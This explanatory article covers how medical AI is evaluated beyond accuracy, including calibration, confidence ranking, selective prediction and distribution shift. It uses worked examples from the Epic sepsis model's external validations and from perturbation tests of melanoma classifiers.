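# Testing Medical AI for Robustness and Uncertainty as Well as Accuracy

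## What accuracy measures, and what robustness and uncertainty add

Medical AI systems take in a scan, blood results or a written question about a patient and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or an answer. Developers test a system on cases whose true outcome they already know, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Accuracy does not measure robustness or uncertainty, which also affect patients. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or settings change in ways that should not change the answer, or that occur in ordinary practice, such as a new scanner or a differently worded question. Uncertainty is about whether anything in the system's output helps a clinician tell the answers that are probably right from the ones that need a second look. Both can decide whether a tool is safe, as hospitals found with the Epic sepsis model, an alarm that outside researchers tested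 only after it was in use.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Most of the familiar measures are calculated from four counts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The decision threshold is 10%, so a woman with an estimated probability of 10% or more counts as high risk and becomes a candidate for more extensive surgery. The high-risk group included 414 women with cancer and 164 without, and the low-risk group included 20 with cancer and 296 without.

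Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 414 of 578, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, 710 of 894, or 79%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without the disease, but on the day of the decision the clinician knows only whether the model flagged the patient. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic ran ADNEX on 10,000 women, of whom only 500 had a malignant tumour, and suppose, generously, that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would flag 477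 of the 500, along with about 3,387 women whose tumours were benign. Positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 12%, although the model had not changed. Its accuracy would be 66%, compared with 95% for a rule that called every tumour benign.

In their June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues count both effects among the reasons published results fail to carry over to practice. The same masking can happen within a single test set. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* that common diseases dominate most radiology benchmarks, so a model can reach high overall accuracy while consistently failing on rare conditions.

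Accuracy can also fall when a model becomes more useful. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients better, the model's accuracy at the 10% threshold went down. The adjustment raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. That is a good trade for a surgeon who acts at 10%, since that surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Accuracy fell because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

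### Ranking patients

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. This ability to rank patients is called discrimination, and ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

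The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked by estimated risk, not on the size of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would have an estimated risk above 1%, and a surgeon who followed the 10% threshold would offer none of them the larger operation.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the AUC deserves. Cabitza and colleagues call it misleading as an overall measure because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use, and they would restrict it to a clinically sensible range. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that the AUC has a clear meaning, which is lost when it is restricted to part of the range, and that the consequences of errors belong in a separate measure that handles them properly. The two positions are closer than they sound, because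 Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful by itself.

A more practical problem is that each of these figures describes only one set of patients. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image classifiers on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran them on radiographs from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For one classifier, the average AUC over the eight findings shared with the Stanford data fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the thresholds set on the training hospital's data, its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, and it flagged just one of the 121 Stanford radiographs with oedema. Someone who saw only the AUC would have missed this failure. The classifier still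 ranked the radiographs reasonably well for oedema, with an AUC of 0.83, but almost all the scores were now below the old threshold. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so applying a single correction to all the thresholds would not have fixed the problem.

Only external validation can reveal such a failure, because it tests the model on patients from a place or period that the developers did not use to build it. External validation remains uncommon in some fields. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, cite a review of 44 deep-learning studies of Alzheimer's disease, of which seven (15.9%) reported external validation.

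### Calibration

Calibration concerns the size of the probabilities that the AUC ignores. A calibrated forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on many days will see rain on 60% of them, in the example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for a classifier as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

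where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence attached to the prediction. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

The probability can be the risk of disease or the chance that the model's answer is correct. If a model estimates a woman's risk of cancer at 3% and answers "benign", its confidence in that answer is 97%. A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. It does not have to be a probability.

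A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX's developers built the model with patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, even though its AUC was 0.91. Cabitza and colleagues describe calibration as more transportable than accuracy or positive predictive value, but the ADNEX result is one reason not to assume this.

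The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Guo and colleagues used this measure to show that the larger neural networks of the 2010s had become more accurate but worse calibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still lower the training penalty by raising the network's confidence, which makes it overconfident on new cases. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number, fitted on held-out cases, before converting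 them to probabilities.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still be miscalibrated. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) note that the value depends on the bins and is too high when there are few cases per bin. It can also be too low, because errors within a bin can cancel. For example, a model might have 92% confidence on half its cases and be right on 99% of them, and have 99% confidence on the other half and be right on 92%. With ten equal-width bins, all these predictions fall in one bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With twenty, the two halves fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.07.

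The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A prediction of 99% scores 0.0001 if the event occurs and 0.98 if it does not. The score also depends on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the prevalence as their probability scores 0.25 when half of them have the disease and about 0.01 when one in a hundred has it. The Brier score is therefore useful for comparing models on the same patients but means little alone. Some machine-learning papers add up the squared differences over every possible answer, which doubles the score when there are two.

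### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 cases and each gets 900 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 90%, and model B gives every answer 99%. Model C gives 800 answers a confidence of 98%, and 16 of them are wrong. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 58%, and 84 of them are wrong. For the Brier score, each confidence is the stated probability that the answer is right.

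| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Error rate on the 800 cases kept after referring 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all cases | 0 | 0.090 | about 10% |
| B | 99% on all cases | 0.09 | 0.098 | about 10% |
| C | 98% on 800 cases, 58% on 200 | 0 | 0.064 | 2% |

The ECE can be checked from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Model A's gap is zero, and model B's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.09. Model C is right on 784 of 800 high-confidence cases (98%) and 116 of 200 low-confidence cases (58%). Both rates match its confidence, so its gaps are also zero.

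The Brier score, where lower is better, separates A from C because it also rewards a model for distinguishing the cases it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Model A states 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time, which gives a score of 0.090. Model B scores 0.008 higher because it is overconfident, and this difference is the square of the 0.09 gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Model C scores 0.026 lower than A because it divides its cases into a group where it is nearly always right and a group where it is right little more than half the time.

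That division is useful for referral, in which the model passes a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. If model C refers its 200 low-confidence cases, 16 errors remain among the other 800, an error rate of 2%. Models A and B provide no basis for choosing which cases to refer, so any 200 they refer will contain about 20 errors, and the error rate on the rest will stay near 10%. How much patients gain depends on the clinicians. With model C, the total falls from 100 errors to 36 if clinicians err on a tenth of the referred cases, but stays at 100 if they err on those cases as often as the model does.

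So model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Temperature scaling would not help model B either, because it would lower B's confidence from 99% to 90% and make B the same as A. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats calibration and ranking as independent requirements, and a score can meet either without the other. According to Brom and Li, calibration is a property of groups of predictions and gives no information about any single one.

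The errors that matter most for safety are silent failures, which are wrong predictions made with such high confidence that nothing flags them for review. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) observe in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can produce many of them. Model A has 100 silent failures, because it makes all its errors at 90% confidence, while Model C has 16.

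### Letting a model decide only some cases

Model C makes selective prediction possible, in which the model decides only the cases where its confidence is highest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system as a classifier paired with a selection function that either lets the answer through or replaces it with "don't know". Coverage is the share of cases let through, and risk here means the error rate among them.

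Lowering the confidence threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. For model C, risk stays at 2% until coverage reaches 80%, then rises to 6.4% at 90% coverage and 10% at full coverage as the low-confidence cases are included. For models A and B, it stays at 10% throughout. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, about 0.03 for C and 0.10 for the other two. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area as the main measure of failure detection because it reflects both how many errors a classifier makes and how well the confidence score separates them from correct predictions.

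A related figure, the AUROC of confidence, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The calculation is the same as for the AUC, with right and wrong answers in place of patients with and without the disease. Model C has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which makes 90,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 65,856 pairs, and the two tie in 22,288. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUROC of 0.86. For Models A and B, every pair ties, so both score 0.5, the value for chance.

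Ties are common when a system reports its confidence in round numbers, so it is worth checking how a paper that reports this figure counts them. Chapagai and colleagues count each tie as half. The formula in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) counts only the pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher, which would give model A 0 and model C 0.73.

The AUROC of confidence also ignores how many errors a classifier makes. A classifier that made a hundred more errors, all with very low confidence, would improve this score but serve patients worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the risk–coverage curve.

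Real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones less cleanly than model C's. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a classifier's score and its threshold, and tested how well it separated correct flags from false ones. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69 across their hospitals and models. On the Hanoi radiographs, keeping only the more confident half of one network's flags cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, a useful reduction that still leaves a radiologist with about two false flags in every five.

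Better calibration does not reliably make a model's confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) reports that several calibration methods lowered confidence in correct answers so much that it overlapped more with confidence in wrong ones. It also finds that other training strategies can improve calibration and separation together.

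A confidence threshold is more reliable if it is chosen with a margin for sampling error. Without one, a threshold chosen because a test sample shows, say, 2% errors above it will tend to do worse on the next sample. Brom and Li chose thresholds without a margin in 190 evaluations of text classifiers, and accuracy fell below the target in 147 of them. A procedure that included a margin met the target in all 190. Geifman and El-Yaniv had earlier used such a margin to keep the true error rate under a chosen target with a chosen probability. On a standard set of small everyday photographs, they could guarantee an error rate under 1%, with 99.9% probability, while covering 78% of the images.

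These guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample, which will rarely be exactly true in a hospital. Brom and Li set a threshold on English text for a 95% guarantee and applied it to 51 other language settings, where the guarantee held in eight. When Jaeger and colleagues degraded the test images, risk guarantees began to fail.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Bungert and colleagues distinguish three kinds in medical imaging, and each needs a different test.

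A corruption shift is a loss of image quality, such as blur, noise or poor lighting. Researchers can simulate it with a perturbation test, which alters inputs in a controlled way and measures how the output changes. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and the original image's correct answer still applies because the patient is the same. But they cover only the faults that someone thought to simulate.

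An acquisition shift occurs when images come from a new site with different equipment or a different protocol. The images may be of excellent quality and still differ in ways that the model detects. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the numerical features that software extracts from tumour scans vary with X-ray tube voltage, slice thickness and reconstruction settings, none of which relate to the tumour itself. Measures of texture and brightness are affected most, while measures of shape are more stable. Testing for this kind of shift requires real data from other sites.

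A manifestation shift occurs when a form of disease appears that was missing from the training data. Bungert and colleagues created one by withholding certain types of skin lesion during training and then testing the classifier on whether those lesions were benign or malignant. The categories stay the same, but the withheld malignant lesions look different from any the model learned to classify as malignant, so sharper images or a matching scanner would not help.

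Moving a model between hospitals usually involves several of these changes at once, and the reference labels may change too. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, every Hanoi radiograph was taken from back to front, whereas almost two in five of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. The NIH labels came from software that mined written reports, and the Hanoi labels from the consensus of five radiologists. One network's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, and the researchers think cleaner labels are a likely reason. A model can therefore score higher at a new hospital without working better there. Lin and colleagues warn that a model validated on historical data may also degrade unnoticed as imaging protocols and diagnostic criteria change over time.

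### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

A model's low confidence can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity inherent in the data. For example, an early tumour and a harmless scar may look identical on a scan, and no amount of training on such scans would teach the model to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, such as when its training data included few lesions of a particular type, and more examples would reduce it. Chen and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty may rise under distribution shift, so it is especially important to monitor when a model moves to a new hospital.

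A single confidence figure, even a calibrated one, does not show whether a case is inherently uncertain or the model lacks experience with cases like it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates this with a program that predicts coin tosses and gives heads a 50% chance. The coin may be fair, in which case no better prediction exists. Or there may be two coins with opposite biases that the program cannot tell apart, in which case a program that could distinguish them could predict much better. The forecasts are calibrated either way. Model C's 200 cases at 58% confidence have the same ambiguity. If the image does not contain enough information for a diagnosis, the patient needs a different test, such as a biopsy. If the model merely lacks experience with such cases, a specialist who has seen many may be able to make the diagnosis from the same image.

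Developers estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring disagreement between predictions. They can train several networks on the same task and compare the answers, or run one network many times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the answers vary widely, the training data probably did not contain enough information to settle on one. The resulting scores do not always separate correct answers from errors better than the probability the network assigns to its top answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared Monte Carlo dropout with this probability on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, keeping the 60% of cases each method rated most confident. The error rate among the kept cases was 10% with the top-answer probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout.

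## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital alarm tested after it was in use

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and clinicians miss cases. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use electronic records from Epic Systems. The company supplies a model that runs inside those records and updates a score for each patient's risk of sepsis as often as every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, doctors and nurses who open the patient's chart see an alert.

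The first version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

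By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They had little evidence of how well it worked except Epic's own figures. Bennett and colleagues had tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, but one member of the team worked for Epic. In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had a licence for the model, published what they described as the first independent validation.

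### The Michigan results

The Michigan team examined 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents. The researchers also judged the model's calibration poor.

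Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold sensitivity was 33%, and 18% of hospitalizations triggered an alert. Together with the prevalence, these figures determine the share of alerts that were right:

Positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / alert rate = 0.33 × 0.066 / 0.18 ≈ 0.12

About 6,900 hospitalizations triggered an alert, and 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. The other 1,709 patients with sepsis triggered no alert. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have been right 7% of the time, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

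On a ward that admits 100 such patients, 18 would trigger an alert, and two of those 18 would have sepsis. Another four or five patients with sepsis would trigger no alert. Staff would evaluate about eight patients for each case found, according to Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which does not fit the study's sensitivity and alert rate.) The figure of eight applies if staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they reassessed the patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would do 109 evaluations per case.

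Clinicians would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, which is one in every 38 of all the patients who triggered an alert. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

### Epic's objection

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. According to the company's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses. This reasonably answers the complaint about false alarms. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than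 67% of the sepsis cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, because clinicians might otherwise have missed them. Both sides accepted the number but disagreed about whether finding these patients was worth the work of responding to the alerts. Over the ten and a half months of the study, the model flagged roughly 22 patients a day across the hospital, including one patient with late-treated sepsis about every other day.

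Epic and Singh's team disagreed more fundamentally about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh argued that billing practice varies between services and hospitals, and that a model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognized. His team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores that came too late to help. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

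### How much of the gap the definition explains

The Michigan team changed both the label and the timing, so its study alone cannot separate their effects, but other studies can, at least roughly. Bennett and colleagues used billing codes as the outcome and counted scores from any point in the stay. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, of 77,000 hospitalized adults, that kept the definition of sepsis fixed and varied only which scores counted.

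| Study of the first version | Definition of sepsis | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2019 | Billing codes | Whole stay | 0.73 |
| Michigan, 2021 | Clinical criteria | Late scores removed | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Clinical criteria | Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Clinical criteria | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Clinical criteria | Before a blood culture order | 0.53 |

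With billing codes, the model's score at the Colorado hospitals still fell just short of Epic's range. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another study using billing codes did reach 0.83. The two studies covered different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is loose.

Dutta and colleagues provide a tighter comparison, although for the model's second version. They checked the same set of scores, from 198,494 encounters at the Massachusetts hospital system Mass General Brigham, against three clinical definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting rule, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. If the first version was equally sensitive to the definition, a difference of 0.09 would account for somewhere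 between half and two-thirds of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range.

Timing has a larger effect. In the second Michigan study, changing the timing lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.62, a drop larger than the disputed gap, with no billing codes involved. Epic's and Michigan's figures can therefore both be correct for the same model, but only Michigan's cover the period when a warning would be useful.

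This is probably because some of the inputs record what clinicians have done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the record, and the score goes up. When the model is evaluated over the whole stay, that rise looks like successful prediction. Before doctors ordered a culture, the model ranked patients hardly better than chance. Bennett and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2019, when the score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

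### Results at other hospitals

A 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the first version of the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest, at 0.72, at two hospitals where between 4% and 5% did (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*). Very ill patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes them harder to rank by sepsis risk.

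Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and obtained a pooled AUC of 0.65. All eleven results were below Epic's range. In a statement to the reporter Vaidya, Epic responded that the review mostly covered first-generation models and pointed to tests of its current model.

Hospitals kept installing the first version after the Michigan results. Harris Health in Houston switched it on in December 2022. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) followed 145,885 emergency visits there over the next year. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in 550 of those (7.6%) the patient developed sepsis within six hours. The figure rises to 31% over the entire hospital stay, but that includes alerts that appeared after sepsis had begun. This was the case for half of the alerted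 patients with sepsis, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, defines sepsis by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and lets a hospital retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still ran the original, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

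That study, whose first author also led the 2021 validation, covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new model to local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Comparing this with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the new study included emergency patients who went home the same day and are easy to rank as low risk. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 when such patients were included, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

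It is fairer to compare the two versions on the same patients. In that comparison, the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the revised model scored higher at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

The threshold needed to reach 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The researchers calculated the 60% without patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour but had no complete blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they had been included, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there.

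The new version depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 across the sites. Dutta and colleagues, who kept the scores hidden from clinicians, found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting at the first culture or antibiotic order. Stopping at the first lactate order did lower the AUC, from 0.89 to 0.75, so the new version may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. Because the Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and antibiotics, it counts patients whose sepsis nobody treated as not having had it, though these are the patients an early warning should find.

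Calibration remains weak. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and the expected calibration error (ECE) under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.05. That is large given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Assigning every encounter a 2.9% risk would have produced an ECE of zero.

### One score per patient, or every alert

Most of these AUCs use one score per patient, usually the highest before onset, but clinicians receive alerts hour after hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient and hourly evaluation on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, using the second version of the model without local training. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so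 it did not count any false alarms from earlier in the stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. The hourly method checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon with a locally trained model. Local training probably accounts for some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much because Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Wong and colleagues found that even the locally tuned models produced 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

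Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts but not the proportion that were false. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same eight-hour rule and found that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can silence a later, correct alert. A hospital that plans to silence repeat alerts therefore needs to test the model with that rule in place.

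*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to show that a model with a higher AUC can make a less effective alert system when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

There is little evidence on whether the model helps patients survive. Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina in which the original model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and they call for a study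 of whether the revised model reduces them.

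## Skin photographs and scans: testing models on altered images

Hospitals could test the Epic sepsis model only by collecting records from thousands of their own patients. Developers of image-reading models can look for weaknesses with less effort by using a perturbation test, which reuses existing test images and their diagnoses.

### Building a perturbation test

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) established the approach in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by degrading everyday photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital fault. A medical version has to start from the faults that occur in medical images, which differ by type of image. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose faults separately for each of 12 collections of medical images. Microscope slides get stain deposits and air bubbles. Skin images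 get the black corners left by a dermatoscope, the magnifier used to examine moles, and the characters a camera prints over the picture. Ultrasound images get speckle noise.

Each alteration then needs a range of severities, usually five. Changes that are too mild reveal nothing, and changes that are too strong produce images that no clinic would accept. How different an altered image looks from the original, which some researchers use to set the levels, is a poor predictor of how much performance will drop. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which used general images, a slight glass-like blur could reduce performance as much as heavy JPEG compression, and one mild alteration lowered a model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Strong alterations also weaken the assumption that the label still holds. For example, if blur hides a small melanoma from dermatologists too, missing it is not evidence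 of a weakness specific to the model.

The usual result is lost accuracy. Di Salvo and colleagues add up how much a network's error rises over the five severities and divide by the rise for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

Relative error for corruption c = Σₛ (Eₛ,c − E_clean) / Σₛ (Eₛ,c − E_clean for AlexNet)

Here E is one minus balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across classes, and s is the severity. A value below 1 means that the network lost less balanced accuracy than AlexNet did. Two of the networks, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16, had almost the same balanced accuracy on unaltered images (79.8% and 78.9%), but on altered images DenseNet121 fell to 59.4% and ViT-B/16 to 72.0%. A buyer who compared only the scores on unaltered images would have chosen DenseNet121, the network more affected by the alterations.

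Accuracy can also stay almost the same when many individual answers change. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 moles, and rotating the photographs turns six right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by one point, but 11 moles get a different result. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how often the top answer changes across a series of slightly altered images. Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) likewise test accuracy and stability separately in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. From 319 biopsy-verified images of melanomas and moles, they made one set that imitates poor image quality and another for measuring how stable the answers are under small changes. All four networks they tested had trouble with both.

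### Melanoma classifiers as good as dermatologists

By 2021 several neural networks had matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether such networks were ready for clinical use. They trained their own networks, and their main model, an average of five, performed about as well as dermatologists on three sets of images. One set came from veterans in San Francisco whose doctors had sent photographs to a dermatologist for remote diagnosis. Fourteen US dermatologists judged 101 lesions from this set. To match the dermatologists' sensitivity, the researchers set the model to flag any lesion with an estimated melanoma probability above 20.9%.

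For 79 lesions in that set, the clinic had taken more than one photograph during the same visit. For 24 of them (30%), the model flagged one photograph and cleared another, so the result depended on which photograph was used. With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

The team then altered single photographs by rotating them, mirroring them and changing the brightness and contrast. This changed the answer for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%), and for 6.5% to 22% of lesions across all the test sets. Most shifts in probability were tiny, with a median of 0.014, and they mattered only when they moved a lesion's probability across the threshold. A lesion counted as inconsistent if any one of the alterations changed its answer, so these percentages are higher than the chance that a single rotation would do so. The researchers were still surprised, because the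 training images had included rotated and brightened copies. Averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of each test image did not improve its AUC.

The model was also overconfident on every test set, even after temperature scaling. On the veterans' photographs, the researchers expected 90.7% accuracy based on its results on validation images, but observed 77.2%. On 100 high-quality dermatoscope images, its eighth most confident answer was wrong, a silent failure.

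The model's confidence also did not show when a condition was missing from its training data. The researchers tested it on 1,650 images of two such conditions: actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that can turn cancerous, and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. It was about as confident on these as on melanomas. A special training method that lets a network withhold predictions on hard cases did not help.

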